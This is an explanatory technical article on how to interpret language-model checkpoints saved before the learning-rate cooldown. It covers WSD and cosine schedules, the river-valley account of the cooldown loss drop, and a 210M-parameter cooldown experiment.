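# Interpreting model checkpoints saved before the learning rate is lowered

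## What an unannealed checkpoint is and why it matters for analysis

An unannealed checkpoint is a copy of a language model's weights that developers saved during training, while the learning rate was still high. Researchers who study how models acquire their abilities download a series of checkpoints and measure what changes inside the network from one to the next. For years the standard practice was to lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, but many newer runs keep it high for most of training and lower it only in a final phase, called cooldown, decay or annealing. Weights saved before that phase are noisier than those of a finished model and predict text less well, so findings about their internals may partly reflect the noise.

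A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens. A model that assigns the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0 nats. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate scales this move. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one step, sometimes saved with the optimizer's state, the running statistics of past gradients needed to resume the run exactly.

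A batch is only a sample of the data, so its gradient points roughly, not exactly, in the right direction. At a high learning rate the weights never settle, because each step adds a new error while correcting earlier ones. Lowering the rate shrinks these errors. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of small-model training, a run with no cooldown reached a training loss of 3.188 nats, and one that lowered the rate over its last 20% reached 3.125. With the loss 0.063 nats lower, the typical probability of the right token is about 6.5% higher. The comparison is rough, because a run with a 10% cooldown ended at 3.234, worse than no cooldown, and all the losses are multiples of 1/64 of a nat, which suggests coarse logging.

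Analysts could ignore the cooldown if it changed every measurement by the same proportion, and for some purposes this seems nearly true. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) left the cooldown out of their scaling experiments after small tests in which the best training settings stayed the same and the loss differed by a constant factor. But they tested only loss and settings, and the cooldown might affect a probe or a feature dictionary quite differently.

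### Three schedules

Take a run with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and ignore the warmup, the short opening stretch in which the rate climbs to that peak. Under cosine decay the rate then follows half a cosine wave down to a floor, typically a tenth of the peak:

rate at step t = floor + ½ × (peak − floor) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here T is the planned last step. With T = 100,000, the rate at step 50,000 is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴.

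A constant schedule keeps the learning rate the same at every step, for example at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Developers usually lower the rate before releasing a model, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for skipping this decay when the model will be fine-tuned.

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) combines a long constant phase, the trunk, with a short cooldown. If the cooldown runs from step 80,000 to step 100,000 and lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, the rate is still at its peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ at step 50,000 and has fallen to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ by step 90,000. Many developers prefer the curve peak × (1 − √x), where x is the share of the cooldown completed, because it drops faster at first.

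| Schedule (rates in units of 10⁻⁴) | Step 50,000 | Step 90,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine planned for 100,000 steps | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Cosine planned for 200,000 steps | 2.60 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| Constant | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| WSD, straight-line cooldown | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| WSD, 1 − √x cooldown | 3.00 | 0.88 | 0 |

By step 50,000, the two cosine runs have processed the same amount of text, but their weights differ because their learning rates began to diverge right after warmup. As Xu (2026) puts it in *Survey of Optimizers*, "The endpoint enters every step." On a trunk, the checkpoint at step 50,000 is the same whether the developers later stop at 60,000 or at 600,000. However, the same survey reports that the best peak rate seems to fall roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so the developers may already have a length in mind when they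 pick the peak.

A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run is partly annealed, and it performs worse than a model could have after the same amount of training. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared cosine runs of several lengths and found that the best model at each step count came from the run whose cosine schedule ended at that step.

The checkpoints of a cosine run therefore differ both in how much training they have had and in how far the rate has dropped. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of the open model families Pythia and OLMo 2, faced this problem when it continued training from checkpoints of different ages. It used one fixed rate for all the continued runs of a given model, so that the results would not depend on where each checkpoint fell on the original schedule. Trunk checkpoints already share a rate, so they are easier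 to compare with one another, but all of the change that comes from lowering the rate then happens at the end of training.

### Open models that use WSD

Developers like WSD because they don't have to fix the length of a run in advance. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) planned a main phase of 9 trillion tokens for a pair of Swiss models, then extended it without changing the schedule. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026) chose WSD for a Japanese model family because the token budget might change and they wanted comparable checkpoints at several budgets. Other open runs with a documented WSD schedule are *SmolLM3* (Hugging Face, 2025); *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a continuation of the Swiss models; *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages; and *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil model.

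| Model | Trunk | Cooldown | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | to 10T tokens | 10T to 11.1T, to zero | Hugging Face |
| Apertus 8B and 70B | to 13.5T | 13.5T to 15T, to 10% of peak | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 3.6T further tokens | 0.4T, to 10% of peak | Xu and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 1.6T further tokens | 0.4T, to 10% of peak | Xu and colleagues |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, first phase | one trunk, several branches | 0.21T each, ending at 2.1T, 4.2T and 6.3T, to zero | Liu and colleagues |
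| MiniLingua | constant, with one step down | last 10% of the run, to zero | *MiniLingua* |
| Agaram 2.5B | 43.5B | 6.5B | *Agaram 2.5B* |

SmolLM3 is the most convenient of these for downloading trunk weights. The model card *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* lists one checkpoint for every 40,000 steps (94.4 billion tokens), with 105 from the trunk and 13 from the cooldown. The first Apertus release also includes intermediate checkpoints, and the major ones for Apertus 1.5 are in the same online repositories as the final models.

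The open models from the American institute Ai2, which researchers use heavily for this kind of work, do not follow WSD. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a modified cosine schedule for the 7B model. The 32B model had a cosine schedule planned for 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped it at 5.5 trillion, when the learning rate had completed about 99% of its planned drop. The next stage added a linear decay. The newer Olmo Hybrid uses a standard cosine schedule, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*.

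Training settings can change partway through a real trunk. Hernández-Cano and colleagues doubled Apertus's batch size at 8 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 4.4 trillion for the 70B. A larger batch reduces gradient noise by averaging over more text, an effect they compare to lowering the learning rate. Checkpoints from before and after the doubling therefore probably differ in noise, even though the nominal rate is the same. MiniLingua's developers cut the "stable" rate to a fifth of its value after 40,000 steps, and SmolLM3's data mix changed at 8 trillion tokens.

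Cooldowns are poor natural experiments because the learning rate is often not the only thing that changes. In SmolLM3 and both generations of Apertus, better data was introduced just as the rate began to fall. *Agaram 2.5B* lists three simultaneous changes (rate, data and context length) and concludes that the loss curve cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. *MiniLingua* attributes its sharp drop in loss to the data, but the rate was falling over the same steps, so the curve alone cannot support that. Comparing a public model's last checkpoint before the cooldown with the released model therefore usually measures the combined effect of several changes.

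The gap between an unannealed checkpoint and its cooled version is not always large. The loss curve of Apertus 70B showed no clear bend when the cooldown began, and its benchmark scores did not jump. The developers' main guess was that the peak learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, had been too low. Xu and colleagues later found that twice that rate worked better, which fits the guess. Unannealed checkpoints therefore vary in how much cooling would change them, and one trained at a low learning rate may already be close to its cooled version.

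### What researchers measure

While a model processes a token, it holds a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8B version of LLM-jp-4) that each layer updates. A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to read some piece of information from these numbers, such as whether a noun is plural. High accuracy on new text shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what the presence of information alone can prove. It also matters whether the researcher trains a new probe for each checkpoint or reuses one across the series, because only a new probe can adapt if the relevant direction has shifted a little.

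The readout, or unembedding, is the model's final matrix, which turns a hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers sometimes apply it to hidden states from earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The readout is trained too, so in an unannealed checkpoint it has its own noise.

A sparse dictionary describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or the inside of a quotation. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once. Each feature has one strength on a given token but a separate direction for every checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how far the feature has developed by that checkpoint. If the length is near zero at 1 trillion tokens and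 large at 2 trillion, the feature probably formed in between. A jump across the cooldown is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned something or the feature may only have become easier to pick out.

Benchmark scores are usually the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. They don't measure what happens inside the network, but studies often report them alongside internal measurements. In each LLM-jp-4 branch, Liu and colleagues saw scores improve rapidly once the learning rate began to decay. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the loss rises around a point in weight space, and researchers interpret it as an effective number of parameters.

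### Three snapshots and three meanings of "faithful"

For any point on a trunk, an analyst with enough computing power can choose among three objects. The simplest is the raw checkpoint.

A cooldown branch is a short extra run that starts from a trunk checkpoint and lowers the learning rate, while the trunk continues separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gave every trunk checkpoint of a 1B model its own cooldown of 5 billion tokens before making any comparisons. Keeping the trunk separate matters because resuming from cooled weights can raise the loss. Apertus 1.5 started from the cooled Apertus 1.0, and when its developers raised the rate again, the loss on text rose slowly until the next cooldown. They added images and audio at the same time, but Xu and colleagues consider the schedule the main cause.

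The remaining option is weight averaging: take the mean, weight by weight, of several checkpoints of one run. Errors that point in different directions partly cancel, with no further training. An exponential moving average (EMA) is the running version, in which older steps count for less and less:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

With β = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Any such average lags behind the training run, and the lag grows with the spacing between checkpoints. Even neighbouring SmolLM3 checkpoints are 94.4 billion tokens apart.

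Which weights are the most faithful depends on what they need to represent. Someone who wants to know why a loss spike occurred, or what a given batch did to the network, needs the raw checkpoint, noise included, because training computed the next gradient from those weights. The Apertus team also needed a raw checkpoint to choose the new peak learning rate for the 70B model. They resumed from one saved before the cooldown, with its optimizer state intact, and compared candidate rates from there. Averaged weights would have been a poor starting point for this test because the run never passed through them.

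An analyst may instead want to study the model that the run would produce if the developers stopped now. Claims about what a system of a given size and training budget can do, or about what users of a release would encounter, concern this finished model. A cooldown branch is the natural choice for studying it, though different cooldown lengths, shapes and data produce different finished models. A branch trained on the trunk's own data isolates the effect of the learning rate, while a branch trained on the developers' special cooldown mix is closer to the released product. Either branch has trained on additional text, so its changes reflect further training as well as the lower learning rate.

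The last candidate is the smooth path that remains once the step-to-step noise is removed. A researcher who wants to date the growth of a feature will often care most about this path. This assumes that such a path exists, as in the picture of training as a river running along a valley floor. If it does, averaging the weights from nearby steps should estimate it well, as long as the window is short enough that the model learns little within it. A longer window blurs the changes the researcher wants to date.

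These aims can lead to different answers to the same question. Suppose a study dates the knowledge of plural nouns by the first checkpoint at which a linear probe passes 90% accuracy. Raw checkpoints might give a date of 3 trillion tokens and cooldown branches a date of 2 trillion. Both dates could be right, because at 2 trillion tokens the running network would not yet hold the information in a form that a linear probe could read that well, but a model finished at that point would.

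## The loss drop during cooldown and the valley picture that explains it

Along the trunk of a WSD run, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a comparable cosine run. Once the cooldown begins, it drops sharply, often to the cosine run's level or lower. Hägele and colleagues compared the two schedules in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. They saw the same drop on training text and on held-out text, and in both cases it closely followed the fall in learning rate. In a 1B model they trained on 100 billion tokens, some benchmark scores rose when the loss dropped, but others did not.

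The loss may drop during the cooldown because the model learns unusually fast then, in which case trunk checkpoints lack much of what the finished model has learned. Or the model may have learned most of it before the cooldown, with noise in the weights hiding the progress. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues for the second explanation, based on a conjecture that the loss is shaped like a river valley.

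### The river and the hillsides

We can picture the loss as a height at every possible setting of the weights. According to the conjecture, the loss around a training run forms a deep valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downwards. At a high learning rate, gradient noise bounces the weights from one side to the other while they drift down the valley. When the rate falls, the weights settle towards the floor and the loss drops.

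The formal definition uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. A river is a curve on which the gradient always points along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, so that the only slope at any point on it runs in the flattest direction. Wen and colleagues also require that this direction be clearly flatter than all the others and that the river turn slowly. The simplest example has two weights:

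L(x, y) = ½hx² − y

Here the river is the line x = 0, the loss falls steadily as y grows, and h is the curvature of the sides.

Near the river, the loss is the sum of two components. The river component is the loss at the point on the valley floor that the weights would reach if they slid down the side without moving downstream. The hill component is the rest of the loss, which comes from sitting above that point. Both are substantial in a trunk checkpoint, and in this picture the cooldown mostly removes the hill component.

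### How much loss the noise adds

One weight is enough to show where the hill component comes from. Take the loss ½hx², whose gradient is hx, and let each batch add an error with mean zero and variance s². One step of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest form of the update, gives

new x = x − η(hx + error) = (1 − ηh)x − η × error

The step shrinks the old displacement by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise with variance η²s². If V is the variance of x, then

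new V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

After enough steps the shrinking and the fresh noise balance, and V stops changing. Setting new V equal to V and solving gives

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

The average excess loss is ½hV, which equals ηs²/(2(2 − ηh)), or about ηs²/4 when ηh is small. Set s² = 1 and try two curvatures and two learning rates:

| Curvature h | Learning rate η | Typical displacement (√V) | Excess loss | Forgetting time, 1/(ηh) |
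|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.026 | 10 steps |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0025 | 100 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.025 | 10,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.0025 | 100,000 steps |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the excess loss to about a tenth, whatever the curvature. A steep direction and a flat one add nearly the same excess loss, because the weights wander much further along the flat one. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result and compares it to the equal sharing of heat energy among the vibrations of a gas, with the learning rate as the temperature. The paper concludes that a cooldown should remove roughly the same amount of loss however long the trunk has run.

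So two trunk checkpoints can lie far apart in weight space mostly because the weights wandered in flat directions, which barely changes the loss. A linear probe takes hidden states as input, so it might pick up some of this wandering. This is a guess from the arithmetic, since nobody in this line of work trained probes.

The last column of the table matters for cooldowns because displacements in flat directions can take longer to fade than the cooldown lasts. A displacement shrinks by the factor 1 − ηh at every step, so it takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade to a third of its size, and lowering the rate slows the fading further. Suppose a cooldown lowers η linearly from 0.1 to zero over 10,000 steps. If we apply the variance formula at each step, the excess loss for h = 1 falls from 0.026 to 0.0007. For h = 0.001, it falls only from 0.025 to 0.019, and the typical displacement falls from 7.1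 to 6.1. A cooled model may therefore still carry much of the trunk's noise in its flattest directions.

Real language models follow the straight-line relation between learning rate and excess loss closely, at least over part of the range. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 124M-parameter model, with a peak rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and a 1,000-step cooldown to various final rates. For the higher final rates, the validation loss fitted 3.145 + 110 × the final rate. On that line, staying at the peak adds 0.066 nats, close to the 0.063 difference between runs with and without a 20% cooldown in *IMU-1*. The relation broke down at low final rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and rose again below that, which the team attributes to the rate dropping too quickly for the noise to fade.

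### Why a high learning rate can win while looking worse

Wen and colleagues prove that, in a river valley, gradient descent travels downstream at a speed proportional to the learning rate. After k steps at rate η, the weights have covered about as much of the river as a perfectly smooth descent would in time ηk. With noise added, the expected loss is the river component at that point plus a hill component proportional to ηs² and to the number of directions across the valley. (Their constant is ηs²/2 per direction, twice the value derived above, because the proof leaves out the factor of ½ in the quadratic loss. The proportions are unaffected.)

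A small example shows the trade-off: L = ½x² − 0.01y with s² = 1, run once at η = 0.1 and once at η = 0.01. The river component of the loss falls by 0.00001 per step in the fast run and by 0.000001 in the slow one. After 1,000 steps, the fast run has gained 0.010 on the river, but its hill component adds 0.026, so its loss is 0.016 above the starting floor. The slow run has gained 0.001 and its hill component adds 0.0025, so its loss is 0.0015 above the floor. The slow run has the lower loss until about step 2,650, even though the fast run is ten times further along the river at every step. A cooldown would reveal the fast run's lead.

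Wen and colleagues analyse a cooldown in which the learning rate falls roughly as one over the number of steps. The hill component shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The weights also keep moving downstream, by an amount that depends on the sum of the remaining learning rates, so some ordinary learning continues during the cooldown.

They tested this last point on Llama-style models of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They cooled each model down three times, ending near 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. After each of the first two cooldowns, they resumed training from the cooled weights at the high learning rate, a variant they call WSD-S. If the cooldown makes real progress along the river, continuing from the cooled weights should not hurt later training. At all three budgets, the loss came within 0.006 nats of a separate cosine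 run tuned for that length. At about 200 billion tokens, WSD-S slightly beat ordinary WSD at every model size for the same total compute.

A comparison at 0.6B parameters suggests that low-loss checkpoints are not all equivalent. After 100 billion tokens, two consecutive cosine cycles gave a final loss 0.04 nats higher than WSD-S. When Wen and colleagues swapped the schedules for the second half of training, the models that had spent the first half on WSD-S still did better. The researchers suspect that a long time at a low learning rate harms a model in a way its loss does not show at first, but they don't identify the damage.

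These runs show that trunk loss is a poor guide to a run's progress, but they don't prove that the valley exists, since any theory that favours a high learning rate followed by a decay would predict similar results. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a clear example of trunk loss being misleading, from a 135M Llama model. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, which stops them from growing and so keeps each step larger relative to their size. A run with weight decay stayed behind a run without it when the cooldown took 10% of training, but overtook it when the cooldown took 30%, so even a cooldown branch can rank two runs wrongly if it is too short.

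### Straight lines between checkpoints

A more direct way to look at the terrain is to take two checkpoints, A and B, and measure the loss of mixtures of their weights:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × A + α × B, for α from 0 to 1

Wen and colleagues trained a 124M GPT-2 on web text. They kept one run at a constant learning rate to 25 billion tokens and branched off a second at 20 billion, lowering its rate over the next 5 billion. They then measured the loss along two lines in weight space, both starting at the 20-billion-token checkpoint and spanning 5 billion tokens of training. Along the line to the constant-rate checkpoint at 25 billion tokens, the loss fell and then rose again, tracing a valley. Along the line to the end of the cooldown, it fell steadily.

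The valley picture explains both shapes. Two trunk checkpoints sit at unrelated positions on the valley's sides, so a line between them tends to cross lower ground. In the one-weight model, the midpoint of two independent positions has half the variance of either, and so half the excess loss. This is also the basic reason weight averaging helps. A cooldown starts on a side of the valley and ends near the floor, so the loss falls along the line from its start to its end.

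Hägele and colleagues had already found that the loss falls steadily along the line between the weights before and after a cooldown. They conclude that the cooldown is a smooth transition into a connected basin. This is mildly encouraging for the analysis of trunk checkpoints, because a hump of high loss along the line would have suggested that the cooled model solves the task quite differently. Still, low loss along the whole line doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same features or circuits at both ends.

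*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) repeated the experiment on a 160M language model and a convolutional image classifier with only 334,000 parameters. In both, the loss formed a valley between late trunk checkpoints and fell steadily across the cooldown, so the cause of these shapes isn't specific to transformers or to text.

One line through a space of 124 million dimensions is weak evidence for a river, though. In a round bowl with noisy gradients, the loss would also dip between two trunk checkpoints and fall across the cooldown. The lines support the idea that noise keeps the trunk from reaching lower loss nearby, but they are much weaker evidence for a single flat channel along which the real progress happens.

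### Certain and uncertain tokens

Wen and colleagues suggest that training on text produces a valley because some tokens are more predictable than others. After "The capital of France is", one continuation is nearly certain. After "I am", hundreds are reasonable, and the model has to learn how likely each one is. They propose that near-certain tokens, which often involve facts, create the flat river direction, and uncertain tokens create the steep sides.

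They work this out in a bigram model, one that predicts each token from the single token before it. The "language" consists of cities and residents' names. Each city has its own distribution of names, and the model keeps one score for every pair of city and name. The uncertainty of a city is

U = 1 − the sum of the squared probabilities of its names

At the best possible scores, the total curvature of a city's loss equals U. For a city where one name has a probability of 99% and nine others share the remaining 1%, U is about 0.02. With ten equally likely names, U is 0.9, so the loss is about 45 times more sharply curved. The curvature is lower in the first case because once the model is almost sure of a name, a small change in that name's score hardly changes its probability.

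The noise also differs between the two cities, which Wen and colleagues' general theorems do not allow for. In the predictable city nearly every sample shows the same name, so the gradients at the best scores are tiny. In the other city each sample pushes the scores towards a different name. It follows from their formulas that the variance of the single-sample gradient noise equals the curvature in every direction. Putting s² = h into the one-weight result gives an excess loss of about ηh/4, which grows with curvature, while the displacement is about the same everywhere. The earlier rule that steep and flat directions add the same excess loss therefore depends on equal noise in all directions. If real text behaves more like the cities, the excess loss comes mainly from uncertain tokens, and a cooldown can reduce the loss most on those tokens.

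The team tested the idea on a real network by fine-tuning a GPT-2, already trained on web text, on sentences of the form "The resident of [city]: [name]", once at a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The more uncertain a city's names were, the more the decaying rate tended to help (the Spearman correlation was 0.388, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly). The decaying run had a lower loss overall but did slightly worse than the constant run on the predictable cities. From this, the team claims that the trunk learns near-certain tokens and the cooldown refines uncertain ones.

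A correlation of 0.388 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and fine-tuning on invented residents is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size in an ordinary run is unknown.

If the claim does carry over, it has consequences for interpretability, though these are inferences that Wen and colleagues did not test. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. Copying a name, closing a bracket and completing "The capital of France is" all have nearly certain answers. The model should therefore develop circuits for these tasks during the trunk, and researchers should be able to find them in unannealed checkpoints without placing their formation much too late in training. The cooldown should mostly change how the model spreads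 probability over several reasonable continuations. Trunk checkpoints would then be more reliable for checking whether a circuit or fact is present than for measuring exact confidence levels or the change in loss when one component is removed.

Evidence on factual recall is mixed. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model learned much of its factual knowledge early, especially facts that appear often in the training text. This is compatible with learning facts at a high learning rate, but frequent facts would probably come first under any schedule. By contrast, *LMEnt* (2025) tracked models trained on a cosine schedule over intervals of 20,000 steps and found that the share of newly learned facts was highest in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Both findings could hold if less noise late in training helps the model answer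 correctly about facts it had already partly learned, since a fact counts as learned only once the model answers correctly. Testing this would require asking the same questions of a trunk and its cooldown branches.

### What the theory leaves out

Wen and colleagues prove their results for a simpler process than real pretraining. They assume the river has one dimension, although they expect similar results for a valley floor with many dimensions. For noisy training, they also assume that the river is straight, that no noise acts along it and that the learning rate is small. They use plain SGD, whereas most language models are trained with AdamW or a related optimizer, which rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients.

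Later work has filled some of these gaps. Liu, Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, and found that the excess loss is still proportional to the learning rate and independent of curvature. Their version leaves out momentum, Adam's running average of past gradients. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) examines momentum and concludes that, when the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum does not itself speed up travel downstream and helps mainly by keeping training stable at a higher learning rate.

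The one-weight model also simplifies by having a single forgetting time, whereas a network has millions of curvatures. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, studied a solvable model with a range of curvatures. The noise in each direction decays exponentially, but directions with different decay rates can add up to a power law, which has a much longer tail. They measured training by the sum of the learning rates so far. In 124M and 300M language models trained with plain SGD, the fitted influence of a burst of noise roughly halved each time that sum doubled. If larger models behave the same way, no cooldown length cleanly separates noise that has gone from noise that remains.

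In the same experiments, runs with the same ratio of batch size to learning rate had nearly identical loss curves when measured this way. By that relationship, when Apertus doubled its batch size partway through the trunk, it would have cut the noise about as much as by halving the learning rate, although Apertus did not train with plain SGD.

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) offer what they call a potentially much simpler explanation of the drop, which doesn't involve a river valley. They computed a known upper bound on the loss of SGD for convex problems, where the loss function never rises above a straight line drawn between any two points on its graph. For cosine and WSD schedules, the resulting curves closely resembled the loss curves of real language models, including the sudden fall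 in the cooldown.

At the best learning rate for each schedule, the bound after T steps is a constant divided by √T, times a factor that depends on the schedule. For a constant learning rate, this factor grows slowly with the length of the run and is about 3.6 at 100,000 steps. With a cooldown over the last 20% of the run, it is about 2.7 and stays there for longer runs. The drop during cooldown is clearest when gradients do not shrink towards zero, because steps of a fixed size then keep the weights from settling.

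Language-model training is not convex and does not use plain SGD, so the match could have been luck. But Belloni and colleagues found that in both of their networks the gradient nearly always pointed broadly towards the final weights, which is a weak form of convexity. Their results therefore support the simpler explanation as well as the valley, and we cannot choose between them from the loss curve alone. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) also derives a WSD-like schedule for hard tasks by balancing learning against the forgetting of noise, without assuming a river.

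All these accounts imply that the weights in a trunk checkpoint have not settled and that part of its loss is temporary. They differ on what the noise hides. The convex bound gives no reason to expect the trunk to learn facts before it learns how likely ambiguous continuations are. That expectation depends on the bigram model and the fine-tuning test, so it deserves less confidence than the basic claim about noise.

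The most substantial correction to the valley picture is that the valley changes shape during training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that early pretraining moves from sharply curved regions to flatter ones. The cooldown moves back toward sharper ones. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) added random noise to the weights of public checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. For Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, this sensitivity stayed level along the trunk and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. Both developers also changed the training data at that point, but Belloni and colleagues measured a similar rise in curvature in a language model trained on one dataset throughout. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports a rapid rise in another 160M model, and *A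 Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) finds the same pattern after allowing for Adam's rescaling.

The one-weight formula shows why this can happen. Its denominator reaches zero at h = 2/η, and at any higher curvature each step overshoots by more than the last. A trunk at η = 0.1 therefore cannot stay anywhere with a curvature above 20. At η = 0.01 the limit rises to 200, so the weights can stay in narrower parts of the valley. Belloni and colleagues compared the main direction of movement in the last fifth of the trunk with that in the first fifth of the cooldown, and found that the cooldown moved into more sharply curved terrain. They call it a "sharp tunnel" that the trunk's larger steps could not follow. If they are right, the cooldown both removes noise from the trunk checkpoint and moves the weights to places the trunk could not reach.

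## A 210-million-parameter model followed through its cooldown

Public cooldowns usually introduce new training data. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran many cooldowns from one trunk checkpoint without changing the text collection. They mainly wanted to find the best way to lower the learning rate, but they also tracked the model's hidden states.

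The model is a Llama-style transformer with 210 million parameters, 24 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The team trained it on SlimPajama, a cleaned public text collection, for 26,400 steps of about 100,000 tokens each. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 6,600 steps, 20% of the total of 33,000. The run was very short, with about 13 tokens per parameter before the cooldown, compared with more than 3,000 for SmolLM3. The team reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

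### One checkpoint, many endings

The team compared several cooldown shapes. A "lowered linear" cooldown drops the rate at once to some fraction of its peak and then follows a straight line to zero. With x as the share of the cooldown completed, the rates are these fractions of the peak:

| Shape | Formula | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 − x² | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
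| Cosine | ½(1 + cos πx) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 1 − x | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mirror cosine | 2(1 − x) − ½(1 + cos πx) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Lowered linear 0.7 | 0.7(1 − x) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Square root | 1 − √x | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

For each shape, Dremov and colleagues ran the cooldown nine times on the same text in nine different orders. They also built a better model for comparison by running nine cooldowns about five times as long on that text, with repetition, and averaging the final weights. They then split the gap between an ordinary branch and this reference model into two parts:

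mean loss of the nine branches − loss of the reference = bias + variance

bias = loss of the nine branches' averaged weights − loss of the reference

variance = mean loss of the nine branches − loss of their averaged weights

Suppose a single weight has loss ½x², with a reference at x = 0, and three branches end at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their mean loss is 0.058. The loss at their average position, 0.3, is 0.045, which is the bias, and the remaining 0.013 is the variance. Averaging the branches removes the variance but leaves the bias, because the whole group stopped short of the better solution at x = 0.

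Cooldown shapes that keep the rate high for longer, such as square and mirror cosine, had low bias and high variance, while shapes that start from a low rate had high bias and low variance. The square-root shape and lowered linear 0.7 balanced bias and variance best, and lowered linear 0.7 gave slightly better perplexity. Their average rates are almost the same, so the square root itself is probably not special. Mirror cosine has the same average rate as the straight line but higher variance, which suggests that the rate late in the cooldown strongly affects how much noise is left. The general pattern held in a 60M model and on a second dataset.

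The same pattern held when the team measured distances between the weights. Branches from the same checkpoint therefore end with different weights, which depend on both the shape of the cooldown and the order of the text. Each branch is only one of a range of possible finished models, so a circuit that appears in one branch but not another may not have been in the trunk checkpoint. Comparing two or three branches with different data orders would show how much the difference between trunk and branch exceeds the difference between branches. The team did not compare circuits or features across its branches, so the experiment does not show whether the variation in weights affects them.

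Changing AdamW's settings during the cooldown could improve perplexity about as much as choosing a better cooldown shape. High values of β₂, which make AdamW average past gradient sizes over more steps, usually worked best. Discarding the optimizer's saved state at the start of a square-root cooldown made the result only slightly worse, which should help anyone who has a public checkpoint's weights but not its optimizer state.

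The team also averaged four branches that had each cooled down on separate text. The average performed better than the individual branches, especially for high-variance cooldown shapes, but worse than one longer run trained on all the same text with a single cooldown.

Dremov and colleagues looked for the river valley by plotting perplexity over a plane in weight space. One axis ran from the trunk checkpoint to the end of the cooldown, and the other followed ten optimizer steps from the current point. Early in the cooldown, the surface looked like a valley running along the first axis, but by the end it looked like a basin. They call this strong evidence for the valley and note that the optimizer steps were almost perpendicular to the first axis.

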